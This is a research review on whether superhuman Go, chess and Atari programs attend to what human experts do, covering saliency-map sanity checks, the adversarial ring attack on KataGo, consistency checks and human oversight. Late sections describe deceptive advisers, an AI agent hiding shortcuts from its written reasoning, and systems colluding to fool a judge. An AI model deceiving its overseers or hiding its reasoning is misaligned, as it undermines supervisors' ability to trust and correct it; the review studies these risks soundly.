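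By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier. Before 2016, the first move to depart from a known sequence was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points.

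Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had diverged from all earlier games by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred sequence and a memorised line would no longer help. These results suggest that players learned something general, but don't show what it was. A player could improve at judging positions without using the same concepts as KataGo.

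The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps test this. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Military service may also leave less time for any kind of practice, so lack of access may not explain the whole difference. The same review reports that younger players improved more than older ones.

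Human moves have also become more like those of the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis by Shin and colleagues of 300 years of Go games, in which players' agreement with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, rose steeply from 2017. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption in the opening moves. The two findings are compatible because Beheim focused on the first two moves, which usually go near the corners and leave little room for a new idea, whereas Shin and colleagues followed each game to move 60.

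Some of the change also began too early for AlphaGo to have caused it. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly parts of the board depend on one another. They added stones at random and recorded whether KataGo's predictions of who would control each of two areas shifted together. From these links they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when a single move can affect many unsettled groups and areas at once.

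Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, but the timing alone is weak evidence, and online play was also spreading then. Players getting better in general is unlikely to be the cause, because among amateurs tension falls as skill increases. Beginners create tension through crowded local fights, while professionals and strong engines create it by leaving several distant areas unsettled.

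Playing this way requires a person to track more of the board at once. The professionals' error rate in balanced positions rises steadily through the late middle game as unsettled fights accumulate, while the error rate of the tournament engines in the study seems to stay low. Professionals appear to have learned to enter the kind of position that engines play, but not to handle it as well as engines do.

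## Telling a real difference from a measurement artifact

Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, but their games don't show which ideas they took from the programs. Studying the programs directly presents a similar problem, because researchers still have to interpret the saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen counted how often researchers had tested such interpretations, then tested three themselves.

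### Explanations that few had tested

In a survey of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about how game agents behave. These 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 of which also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment. In one experiment, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to it. The agent went past without eating it.

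Some other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. No obvious experiment could distinguish a misunderstanding from a learned habit of shooting at divers. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend writing every claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which results in a particular behaviour. A researcher can then change the game and see whether the claim still holds.

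For their own tests, they used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers move any object and then draws the screen as usual. Blurring a patch of the screen, by contrast, creates a picture the game would never show. They repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map: one made by blurring patches, one by painting over objects, and one by calculating how fast the agent's output changes with each pixel.

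The first test concerned a famous explanation of how agents play Breakout. A player who clears a narrow tunnel through the bricks can send the ball above them, where it knocks out many more. The agent's saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall of bricks, including the tunnel, sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirroring the whole scene. Neither change restored the original pattern around the tunnel.

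This is good evidence that the agent has no general skill of aiming at tunnels. It may still aim at the tunnels it usually digs, because an agent that always opens the same side of the wall would learn little about the other side.

In the maze game Amidar, the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same.

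For the maps made by painting over objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's main text describes all but one of these four correlations as insignificant, although three are significant in its appendix. They are weak either way, since even 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

The Amidar result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it may seem. The map suggested that the score mattered to the agent, and changing the score did affect its play. There was no reason for the saliency to fall when the score was wrong, because a wrong score can influence the agent as much as a correct one. The map just didn't show what the agent used the score for. A person could presumably play Amidar with the score covered up, so the agent's use of the score is a good candidate for a real difference between agents and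 people.

The last test examined the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the maps made by blurring showed this relation weakly for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the relation almost disappeared, remaining significant for only one enemy (−0.13). They report no correlation in either case, which is too strong a claim for the first result. But the contrast supports their argument. It suggests that something that usually varies with distance, such as an enemy's place in the maze, made near enemies look more important.

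Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but can't explain it without further experiments. The maps are still popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists them as one of the main ways to explain an agent's choice of action, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

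Researchers can also test the method itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of an image-recognition network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made a new saliency map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if its map still outlines the bird, the map does not explain how the trained network recognised it. In a second check, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

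Gradient maps, which show how fast the output changes with each pixel, passed both checks. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals, hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without learning.

A small example shows how a map can depend on the picture more than on the network. Suppose a network computes

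*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two pixels and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are learned weights. The output changes at the rates *w*₁ and *w*₂, so a map of these rates depends entirely on what the network has learned. Some methods multiply each rate by the pixel's value, which gives *w*₁*x*₁ and *w*₂*x*₂. If *x*₂ is zero, its score is zero whatever the weight. In the grids that tell a chess network where the pieces are, empty squares are zeros, so such a method would highlight only occupied squares even if the network had learned nothing.

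Passing the check with random weights doesn't prove that a map is accurate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that maps of pure noise do extremely well, because two of them never look alike. An accurate map can also fail, because many networks have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. Such a network may behave much as before when that layer's weights become random, and its maps should then stay similar. Guided backpropagation failed the check, but several methods that passed were worse at finding the areas where blurring changed the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passes a modified check, in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks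 as necessary but not sufficient, which seems fair.

According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), methods that remove parts of the input, such as deleting chess pieces, reliably respond when a network's weights are randomized. But the formula that turns the change in output into a score also matters. Huber and colleagues ran this check on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 frames from each. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' formula changed little when they randomized the output layer, even though that layer most directly affects the agent's action. Painting patches black instead of blurring them made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions largely solved the problem.

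Guo and colleagues based their comparison with human gaze on Greydanus and colleagues' method, so their maps may partly show which objects affect the network's output in general, rather than which ones decide its action. The choice of formula can also determine whether an agent seems to watch the score. Every method that Huber and colleagues tested regularly highlighted the score display except SARFA, which never highlighted it in the maps they looked at.

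Similar checks have cast doubt on the features that researchers extract from networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic ratings of how easy features are to interpret can be as high for a language model with random weights as for a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged but randomized part of the extraction tool. The partly random tools scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing what the model had stored, while fully trained tools scored 0.90 and 0.72.

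Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic test, four kinds of tool each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, as Lin and colleagues did for Leela. So the share of variation that Lin and colleagues' components accounted for is, on its own, weak evidence that their features are the ones Leela uses. Their signal for a pawn on g2 has better support, because it is active exactly where the player has a pawn, and removing it affects the move much as removing the pawn does.

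### Rival explanations for a mismatch

A saliency map can pass these checks and still differ from human attention for reasons that have little to do with how the agent and the person choose moves. The table lists the main reasons in chess, with a test for each.

| Rival explanation | How it can produce a mismatch | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural positions | Deleting a piece also changes material, open lines and king safety | Compare legal positions that differ only in the job the piece does |
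| Choice of formula | One formula counts changes to every move, another only to the chosen move | Score the same changes with several formulas |
| Covert attention | The player uses a piece without looking at it | Remove the piece for the player too, and see whether the player's move changes |
| Unequal strength or thinking time | Researchers compare a network's single pass with a master who has minutes to think | Match the ratings, and compare the network with first impressions and the full program with considered moves |
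| Different inputs | The network receives earlier positions and the player sees only one | Keep the board fixed and vary the earlier positions |
| Architecture | The network's design sends information to certain squares, whatever it has learned | Repeat the test on an untrained copy and on a strong network with a different design |
| Backup pathways | Switching off one signal does little because other signals carry the same information | Switch off all the similar signals together |

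Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that changes more than the researcher intended, like a thick finger pressing several keys at once. Deleting a chess piece nearly always does this. It can also produce an illegal board, such as one where the side to move is already giving check. When this happens in Spinnato's method, the program lets the other side move instead, and if the board is still illegal, it counts the position as a draw. Both solutions are reasonable, but they can change a piece's score for reasons unrelated to the piece.

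According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Leela's input contains the current position and the seven before it. If a researcher deletes a pawn only from the current board, the earlier boards still contain it, so the pawn seems to have vanished. Cruz avoided this by using a version of Leela's network that other researchers had retrained to use only the current board. Most gaze experiments also show players a single position, so this version makes the comparison with humans fairer.

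Backup pathways can make an essential piece look unimportant. When Lin and colleagues blocked the bishop's signal in three features, the probability of White's mate on h7 fell only slightly, although the mate depends on the bishop. That test alone would suggest that the network almost ignores the bishop. But steering strongly against the same features reduced the mate's probability to almost zero. The stronger intervention may have pushed the network into a state that never occurs in play, but the result makes it hard to argue that the bishop's signal is unimportant.

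How researchers measure human attention can also change the size of the mismatch they find. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) compared an image-recognition network's map with three kinds of human map: where people looked spontaneously while categorising an image, where they deliberately pointed their gaze, and which areas they selected by hand. For images of single objects, the hand-selected areas were most like the network's map. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze was least like it, and for landscapes all three matched it equally poorly. A chess study could likewise reach different conclusions depending on whether it tracked experts' gaze or asked them to mark areas by hand.

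### When agreement is the artifact

A close match between a program and a person can also be an artifact of the method. People's eyes are drawn to faces, strong contrasts and the centre of a picture, even when these are irrelevant to the task. Müller and colleagues note that image-recognition networks also respond to conspicuous features such as edges and bright areas. A person and a network can therefore produce similar maps without using the same information to reach an answer. In the Atari comparison, even untrained agents' maps partly matched human gaze.

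Adebayo and colleagues warn that researchers can fool themselves. An edge detector often highlights the object that determines the correct label, simply because objects have edges. A person who already knows the label may mistake those edges for an explanation.

Removing a queen changes the evaluation of almost any chess position, and people are likely to notice queens, so a saliency map and an expert could agree on the queen without having anything else in common. To check for this, researchers could rank the pieces by their usual values, and separately by their distance from the squares of the chosen move. Neither ranking requires a trained network. If either matches the experts' marks as well as the engine's saliency map does, the map's agreement with the experts is weak evidence about the engine. SARFA's good match with experts' marks would be more informative if it were compared with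 these two rankings.

### The g2 pawn

Lin and colleagues' explanation of the g2 pawn can be tested if it is restated in Atrey and colleagues' form: the pawn is salient, so the network has learned to represent whether its queen and king are safe, and this makes it play cautiously even when checkmate is available. The restated claim can then be checked against the table.

The choice of formula doesn't explain the effect. Lin and colleagues report raw scores for the three leading moves, with and without the pawn. Based on these scores, the g2 pawn's importance to the pawn capture that the network preferred is 4.55 with Iyer and colleagues' formula, about 0.45 with SARFA, and at least 17 with Greydanus and colleagues' policy formula. These numbers are on different scales, but each shows a substantial effect. Whether the pawn helps or hinders depends on the move. For the checkmate, Iyer and colleagues'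 formula gives −1.55, because the pawn makes the mate less attractive.

Backup pathways can't create an effect this large, since they usually hide importance. But they may explain why the features Lin and colleagues traced from the pawn account for so little of the change. The network's output layer isn't responsible either, because it draws on the start and end squares of each move, and g2 is neither for any of the three leading moves. Other parts of the architecture could still matter, since Lin and colleagues studied only one network.

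Artifacts from unnatural positions are harder to rule out. Switching off the pawn's signal raised the probability of the mate almost as much as deleting the pawn did. These results aren't independent, because both methods remove White's g2 pawn from the information that reaches the later layers. In both cases the queen on h3 loses its protection and the king loses its shelter, so neither method shows which of these matters.

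A better test would move White's queen from h3 to h4 or h5. The queen could still capture on h7 and give the same checkmate, but the g2 pawn would no longer protect it. The researchers could then delete the pawn in this version too. If the mate's probability again rose sharply, the pawn's protection of the queen could not be the main reason. The queen could no longer capture on d7, so the fairest comparison would be between the mate and the pawn capture.

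The assumption here is that masters ignore the pawn, but no one appears to have recorded a master's gaze in this position. A master might notice the pawn without looking at it (covert attention), and might find the mate a little faster when the pawn is gone. Researchers could test this by showing each version of the position to different masters for half a second and asking for a move. If the masters shown the pawn also missed the mate more often, there would be no mismatch to explain.

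The effect might also come from different inputs, since Leela's networks normally receive earlier positions as well as the current one. Testing the same board with several plausible histories would show whether the effect depends on the earlier positions.

The most important explanation is that the network was tested without search. It was not weak without it, since it beat one of Lin and colleagues' human players, rated above 2100, in all five of their games. But with search, Leela would almost certainly try the mating move early, because the network ranks it second, and would find that it ends the game, so the full program should play it. The effect of the g2 pawn is at most a difference between a master's judgement and the network's output before search. It is not evidence that Leela at full strength attends to the wrong things.

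### A standard for a real mismatch

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of a real difference. They trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms and the same network design, then added up the saliency on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. The bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in the others. QR-DQN agents scored roughly the same as the agents that relied less on the bricks, so a difference in skill can't easily explain the result.

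The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost most of their points at some stages of training, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which none of the agents relied on much, had no measurable effect. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. So the saliency maps had identified a difference that affected how the agents played. Beylier and colleagues compared agents only with each other, but a person would presumably keep playing normally if the bricks changed colour.

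These results suggest three conditions that a mismatch between a superhuman agent and human experts should meet before it counts as real:

1. It appears with several methods of measuring the agent, and with more than one measure of human attention.
2. It survives interventions on legal positions, with the same changes shown to the agent and to people.
3. It predicts moves that an account based on what human experts attend to does not.

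The last condition matters most, because a difference that never affects a move has little practical importance. Researchers could test it by building two models that predict the program's moves. One would use only the pieces and squares that experts look at or mark. The other would also use the suspected difference, such as whether a pawn protects the queen. On positions that neither model has seen, the improvement is

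gain = (1/*N*) Σₙ [log *P*₁(*a*ₙ) − log *P*₀(*a*ₙ)]

where *a*ₙ is the program's move in position *n*, *P*₀ is the probability that the human-based model gives it, and *P*₁ is the probability from the model with the added information. If the gain is clearly above zero, the added information helps to predict the program's moves. Adding an unrelated fact about the position should produce no gain.

The g2 pawn explanation has not yet met these conditions, but Lin and colleagues' puzzles could provide a first test of whether it predicts moves. Leela's network failed about 80 of their 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. If it misses mates because it gives weight to the queen's safety, a pawn should protect the mating queen more often in those positions than in similar ones the network solved. The comparison should also account for whether another move wins, since the network loses little by choosing a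 different winning move.

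## What a difference in attention means for human oversight

Suppose the puzzles that Leela's network failed did show that it plays too cautiously when a pawn protects its queen. How much this mattered to a person supervising the program would depend on whether they were trying to predict what it will do, judge whether a particular decision is good, or notice when it fails. A supervisor can do one of these well and the others badly. For example, a club player can predict Leela's next move by running a copy of the program and still not know whether the move is sound.

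### What each job requires

Supervisors need shared attention least when predicting what a program will do, because they can run it or study its past moves. These methods stop working when the program meets a situation that nobody has tried. The saliency maps of Beylier and colleagues' Breakout agents gave a reason to doubt that the agents that relied heavily on the bricks would keep playing well after the bricks changed colour. Anyone who had only watched the agents play would have expected all of them to keep playing well. The agents didn't have to resemble people for the maps to be useful, as long as the supervisor knew how they differed.

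A supervisor can judge a decision by following the reasons for it or by checking how it turns out. In chess, following the reasons is often too hard. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engines often recommend lines that are too difficult for most players. Even the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts called one idea "hard to spot" after Schut and colleagues had shown them the solution.

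A good move for the program can be bad advice for a person. Suppose a sacrifice wins with perfect play, but a club player would find the right follow-up only 30% of the time and lose otherwise. A quieter move that gives the same player a 60% chance of winning is better advice, even though an engine would rank it lower. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes choosing advice by the expected result when a person plays the remaining moves. So a player who turns down an engine's sacrifice because the position looks too difficult may be right.

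To notice a failure, a supervisor needs a warning sign that doesn't come from the program's own evaluation, since that evaluation may be wrong. A human concept, such as a trapped rook, can provide one. A player who sees that a rook is trapped when the program's evaluation doesn't reflect it has a reason to look more closely.

### Reasons or results

The first reason to care about shared attention is that a supervisor who asks why a program chose a move needs an answer in human terms, such as "the knight guards b6". If nothing in the program's computation corresponds to those terms, the answer may be a rationalisation, a convincing reason that did not produce the move. The supervisor would then approve moves that had convincing explanations, whether or not the moves were good. Bad explanations can also directly harm performance, as they did for the puzzle solvers who did worse with two kinds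 of saliency map than with no map.

People may not notice when an explanation is empty, and *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that can test this. Learners saw recommended moves in puzzles about forks and pins, with useful explanations, "placebic" ones (which look like explanations but teach nothing), or none. If learners approve of the placebic explanations as much as the useful ones, their approval is not evidence that an explanation is true.

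The opposing argument is that results and causal tests are enough for oversight. Chess players rely on Stockfish because it wins, and few of them know how it evaluates a position. Researchers can also test what causes a program's behavior without sharing any concepts with it. Lin and colleagues could measure the effect of the g2 pawn whether or not their explanation of it was correct.

The opposing case seems stronger for prediction, but it is weaker for noticing failures. A record of results covers only situations that have already come up, and a causal test covers only changes someone thought to make. Superhuman Go programs had a serious weakness that their excellent record didn't reveal.

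### A danger that people can see

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent won by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that formed a ring. KataGo's network badly misjudged the danger to such groups. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

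KataGo still lost most of its games against this opponent when it used search. With 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one walk through the search tree, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of the games. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. The opponent was a weak Go player that amateurs could beat.

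One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the opponent's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. People can therefore recognise the danger and exploit it. This mismatch also predicts moves that lose games, so it comes much closer than the g2 pawn example to the standard for a real difference.

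An automated search found the weakness, and human knowledge of Go then made it easy to understand. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Other strong programs have also had gaps in basic knowledge. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

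KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the older type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Two of the results in the table, both for the December 2023 version, come from the researchers' own summary, *Beyond the Board*.

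| Program | Visits per move | Games lost to a specially trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on some ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
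| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

These programs faced different opponents, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences, and the 56% for May 2024 doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. The defences did work against opponents that KataGo had already met, and after nine rounds it lost only a few percent of games to them. New opponents then won with slightly different rings, though to a person the differences are subtle and every version is about equally easy to defend against. One opponent found a weakness unrelated to rings and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

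Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn. This is the best evidence so far that a missing human concept can matter in practice, because a player who understands why a ring is in danger doesn't need to study each variation separately. But the networks may represent something about the ring and use it incorrectly. When Wang and colleagues compared two boards that differed by one stone, which decided whether the ring was closed, a few groups of activations in layer 26 differed sharply. Probing for rings of many sizes and changing those activations could help to show which explanation is right.

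### Finding errors without knowing the right move

A supervisor can also catch mistakes without understanding a position at all. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for pairs of answers that can't both be right. They write a check as

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

where the *x*'s are positions, *f* is the program's evaluation, *P* is a relation between the positions and *Q* is a relation that must then hold between the evaluations. For example, if two positions are mirror images of each other, their evaluations should be equal.

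Researchers checked whether Leela's evaluations followed four rules. The evaluation should stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and should change very little after a player makes the move Leela recommends. It should also stay the same if White and Black swap positions, or if the board is rotated or reflected when there are no pawns or castling. Leela used 400 steps of search, enough for superhuman play, and its evaluations ran from −1 to 1.

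| Rule | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

If two evaluations should be equal but differ by 0.5, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more. Errors this large are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black. After the move, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero, because the move allowed White to force mate.

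Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those that produce the largest inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling did. As with KataGo, the rarest failures were easier to find with a program designed to find them.

These checks rely on the rules of chess, not on assumptions about which pieces Leela responds to. They support the view that a supervisor can be useful without sharing a program's concepts. But a check can't show which of two evaluations is wrong, and it misses an error that affects both equally. For example, KataGo would probably misjudge a ring in much the same way if someone rotated the board.

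Another rule that could expose the ring is that no reply by the opponent should lower KataGo's estimate of its chances, because a correct estimate already allows for the best reply. If the estimate drops from 99% to almost zero after an opponent's move, an earlier estimate must have been wrong. In many of these games, however, this check would detect the error only one move before the capture, too late to save the group. Fluri and colleagues stress that passing such checks doesn't prove a program correct.

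### Judging advice from stronger players

Supervisors often have to decide whether to follow a stronger system's advice, and the system may have reasons to mislead them. *Deception Chess*, an informal experiment from 2023, simulated this with human advisers. A weak player played against a chess program with advice from three stronger players. One adviser tried to help the player win, while the other two secretly tried to make the player lose. The organiser roughly estimated the player's rating at 800 to 900 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600.

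The player won, but afterwards was 70% confident that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. The player had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. The player also found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of a good one, which is encouraging for supervisors, who only have to evaluate what a system proposes.

However, the game was a weak test because the opposing program made several simple mistakes and one deceptive adviser spent so long building trust that he never had a chance to do serious damage. When the honest adviser supported a queen move, this deceptive adviser argued against it by citing a danger to the queen that he thought he had invented, but analysis after the game showed that the danger was real. Later, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, and the others were too suspicious to accept.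 A careful supervisor may reject good ideas as sabotage if they look unfamiliar.

The organiser ran only one more game. The player was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900. Short of time, he made a serious blunder on a deceptive adviser's suggestion and lost. Yet once he knew there were two liars, he identified both correctly. The winner of the first game, by contrast, had trusted the wrong adviser. Two games can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that spotting a dishonest adviser and judging a move are separate skills.

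Larger experiments outside chess also give reason for caution. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) found that an adviser who used disinformation when people ignored him swayed participants more than an honest adviser did. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that in a group of AI agents choosing chess moves together, one deceptive member did far more damage than a weak but honest one, and an AI judge missed 61% of the deceivers.

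One possible remedy is to have two advisers argue for opposite answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were more accurate with two opposed advisers than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges went wrong because the single adviser hid the evidence that mattered. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate helps less in subjects such as mathematics and coding than when the debaters can quote a text that the judge hasn't seen. Chess seems closer to mathematics, since the judge can see all the pieces and the difficulty is interpreting the position.

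In the debates between language models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges succeeded more often, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. This suggests that improving the supervisor may help oversight more than making the system's attention look human. The study assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

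### Training agents to look where people look

Supervisors could ask developers to train systems that attend as people do, instead of learning to understand unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this with Atari games. They trained networks to copy the actions of the Atari-HEAD players, and gave some an extra copy of the screen that emphasised where a person would probably look. The networks with the extra copy predicted the players' actions better than the others in all 20 games and scored higher in 19. The average gain in score was 115%.

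Much of this average comes from Breakout, where the score rose by 1,138%. Without that game, the average gain would be roughly 60%. Predictions improved most in games with many relevant objects on the screen, where the same picture could prompt several different actions and gaze helps to show which one the player intended. The trained networks still scored far below the people they copied. Gaze therefore helps an agent imitate a better player, but these results don't show that it would help an agent that already plays better than people.

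An experiment in image recognition tested whether human-like attention makes a capable network worse. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, started with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and uses attention weights to combine them. He adjusted only the parts that compute attention, to reduce

*L* = *L*(summary) + *λ* *L*(map)

The first term measures how far the network's final summary of the picture, which it uses to name the object, has moved from the original. The second measures how much the network's attention map differs from a map of where people looked, estimated from mouse clicks instead of eye movements. The constant *λ* was 1, so both terms had equal weight.

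Tuning made the network's maps more like the human ones on all five measures of similarity, and the network's accuracy stayed about the same, even on distorted pictures. On Knights's scale, the network went from favouring large objects by 0.007 to favouring small ones by 0.009, but people favoured small objects much more strongly, by 0.030.

The same general approach failed with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which has no attention weights to adjust. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its maps and the human ones fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that transformers are better suited to this kind of tuning. But he also used a different type of map, a different *λ* and a lower learning rate for ResNet-50, so the network's design may not be the only reason for the failure. Because the maps became less human-like, the result also doesn't show how human-like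 attention would affect such a network's accuracy.

The larger concern is that the transformer's new attention maps may not reflect a change in how it recognises objects. The training pushed its map towards the human one while keeping its final summary almost unchanged. A network could meet both requirements by recognising objects much as it did before and producing a more familiar map. Knights discusses this risk of circularity and argues that a reversed preference for object size must reflect a deeper change, since he never trained the network to prefer small objects. This isn't convincing, because the human maps already contained that preference, so a network that had only learned to copy them would acquire it too, whatever its original preference.

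An attention map that developers have trained to look human is weak evidence that the network decides as a person would. Similarly, if developers penalise a language model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

Developers could reduce this risk by testing the network with a measure that wasn't used in its training. For Knights's transformer, they could cover the areas where people look and see whether the answer changes more than it did before tuning. For a chess network trained on masters' gaze, they could compare legal positions that differ in one piece. Even if a superhuman network passed, training it to respond only to what masters notice could remove part of what makes it stronger than they are. If the training changed only the map, it could instead hide a mismatch that a supervisor would have taken as a warning.

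### When the result is harder to check

Games make oversight unusually easy. A chess game ends with a clear result, researchers can replay any position repeatedly, and a stronger engine can check a weaker one. None of this is available for a forecast about 2035, but Fluri and colleagues found that consistency checks can still expose errors in such forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one, but for GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of 175 question pairs.

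They also tested whether fixing one inconsistency fixes others. When they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, that failure rate dropped to 2.9%, but the model became no more consistent on reworded questions or on questions about how the probability of one event depends on another. Similarly, KataGo's developers found that training on known ring positions gave only limited protection against new ones. In both cases, a supervisor who only repeated the original test would have overestimated how much the fix had helped.

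Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside games, because Go allows only a limited set of moves each turn and Go programs are already far stronger than people. But they could train opposing programs against an exact, unchanging copy of KataGo. Attackers who can't copy a system or question it freely may take longer to find its weaknesses, and outside inspectors with the same limits may too.

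People could also understand KataGo's mistake because it was about whether a group of stones was safe, which every Go player learns to judge. A system that designs drugs or writes long computer proofs could fail because of something that no person has a concept for. Its attention map might then match an expert's, since the expert would overlook the same thing.
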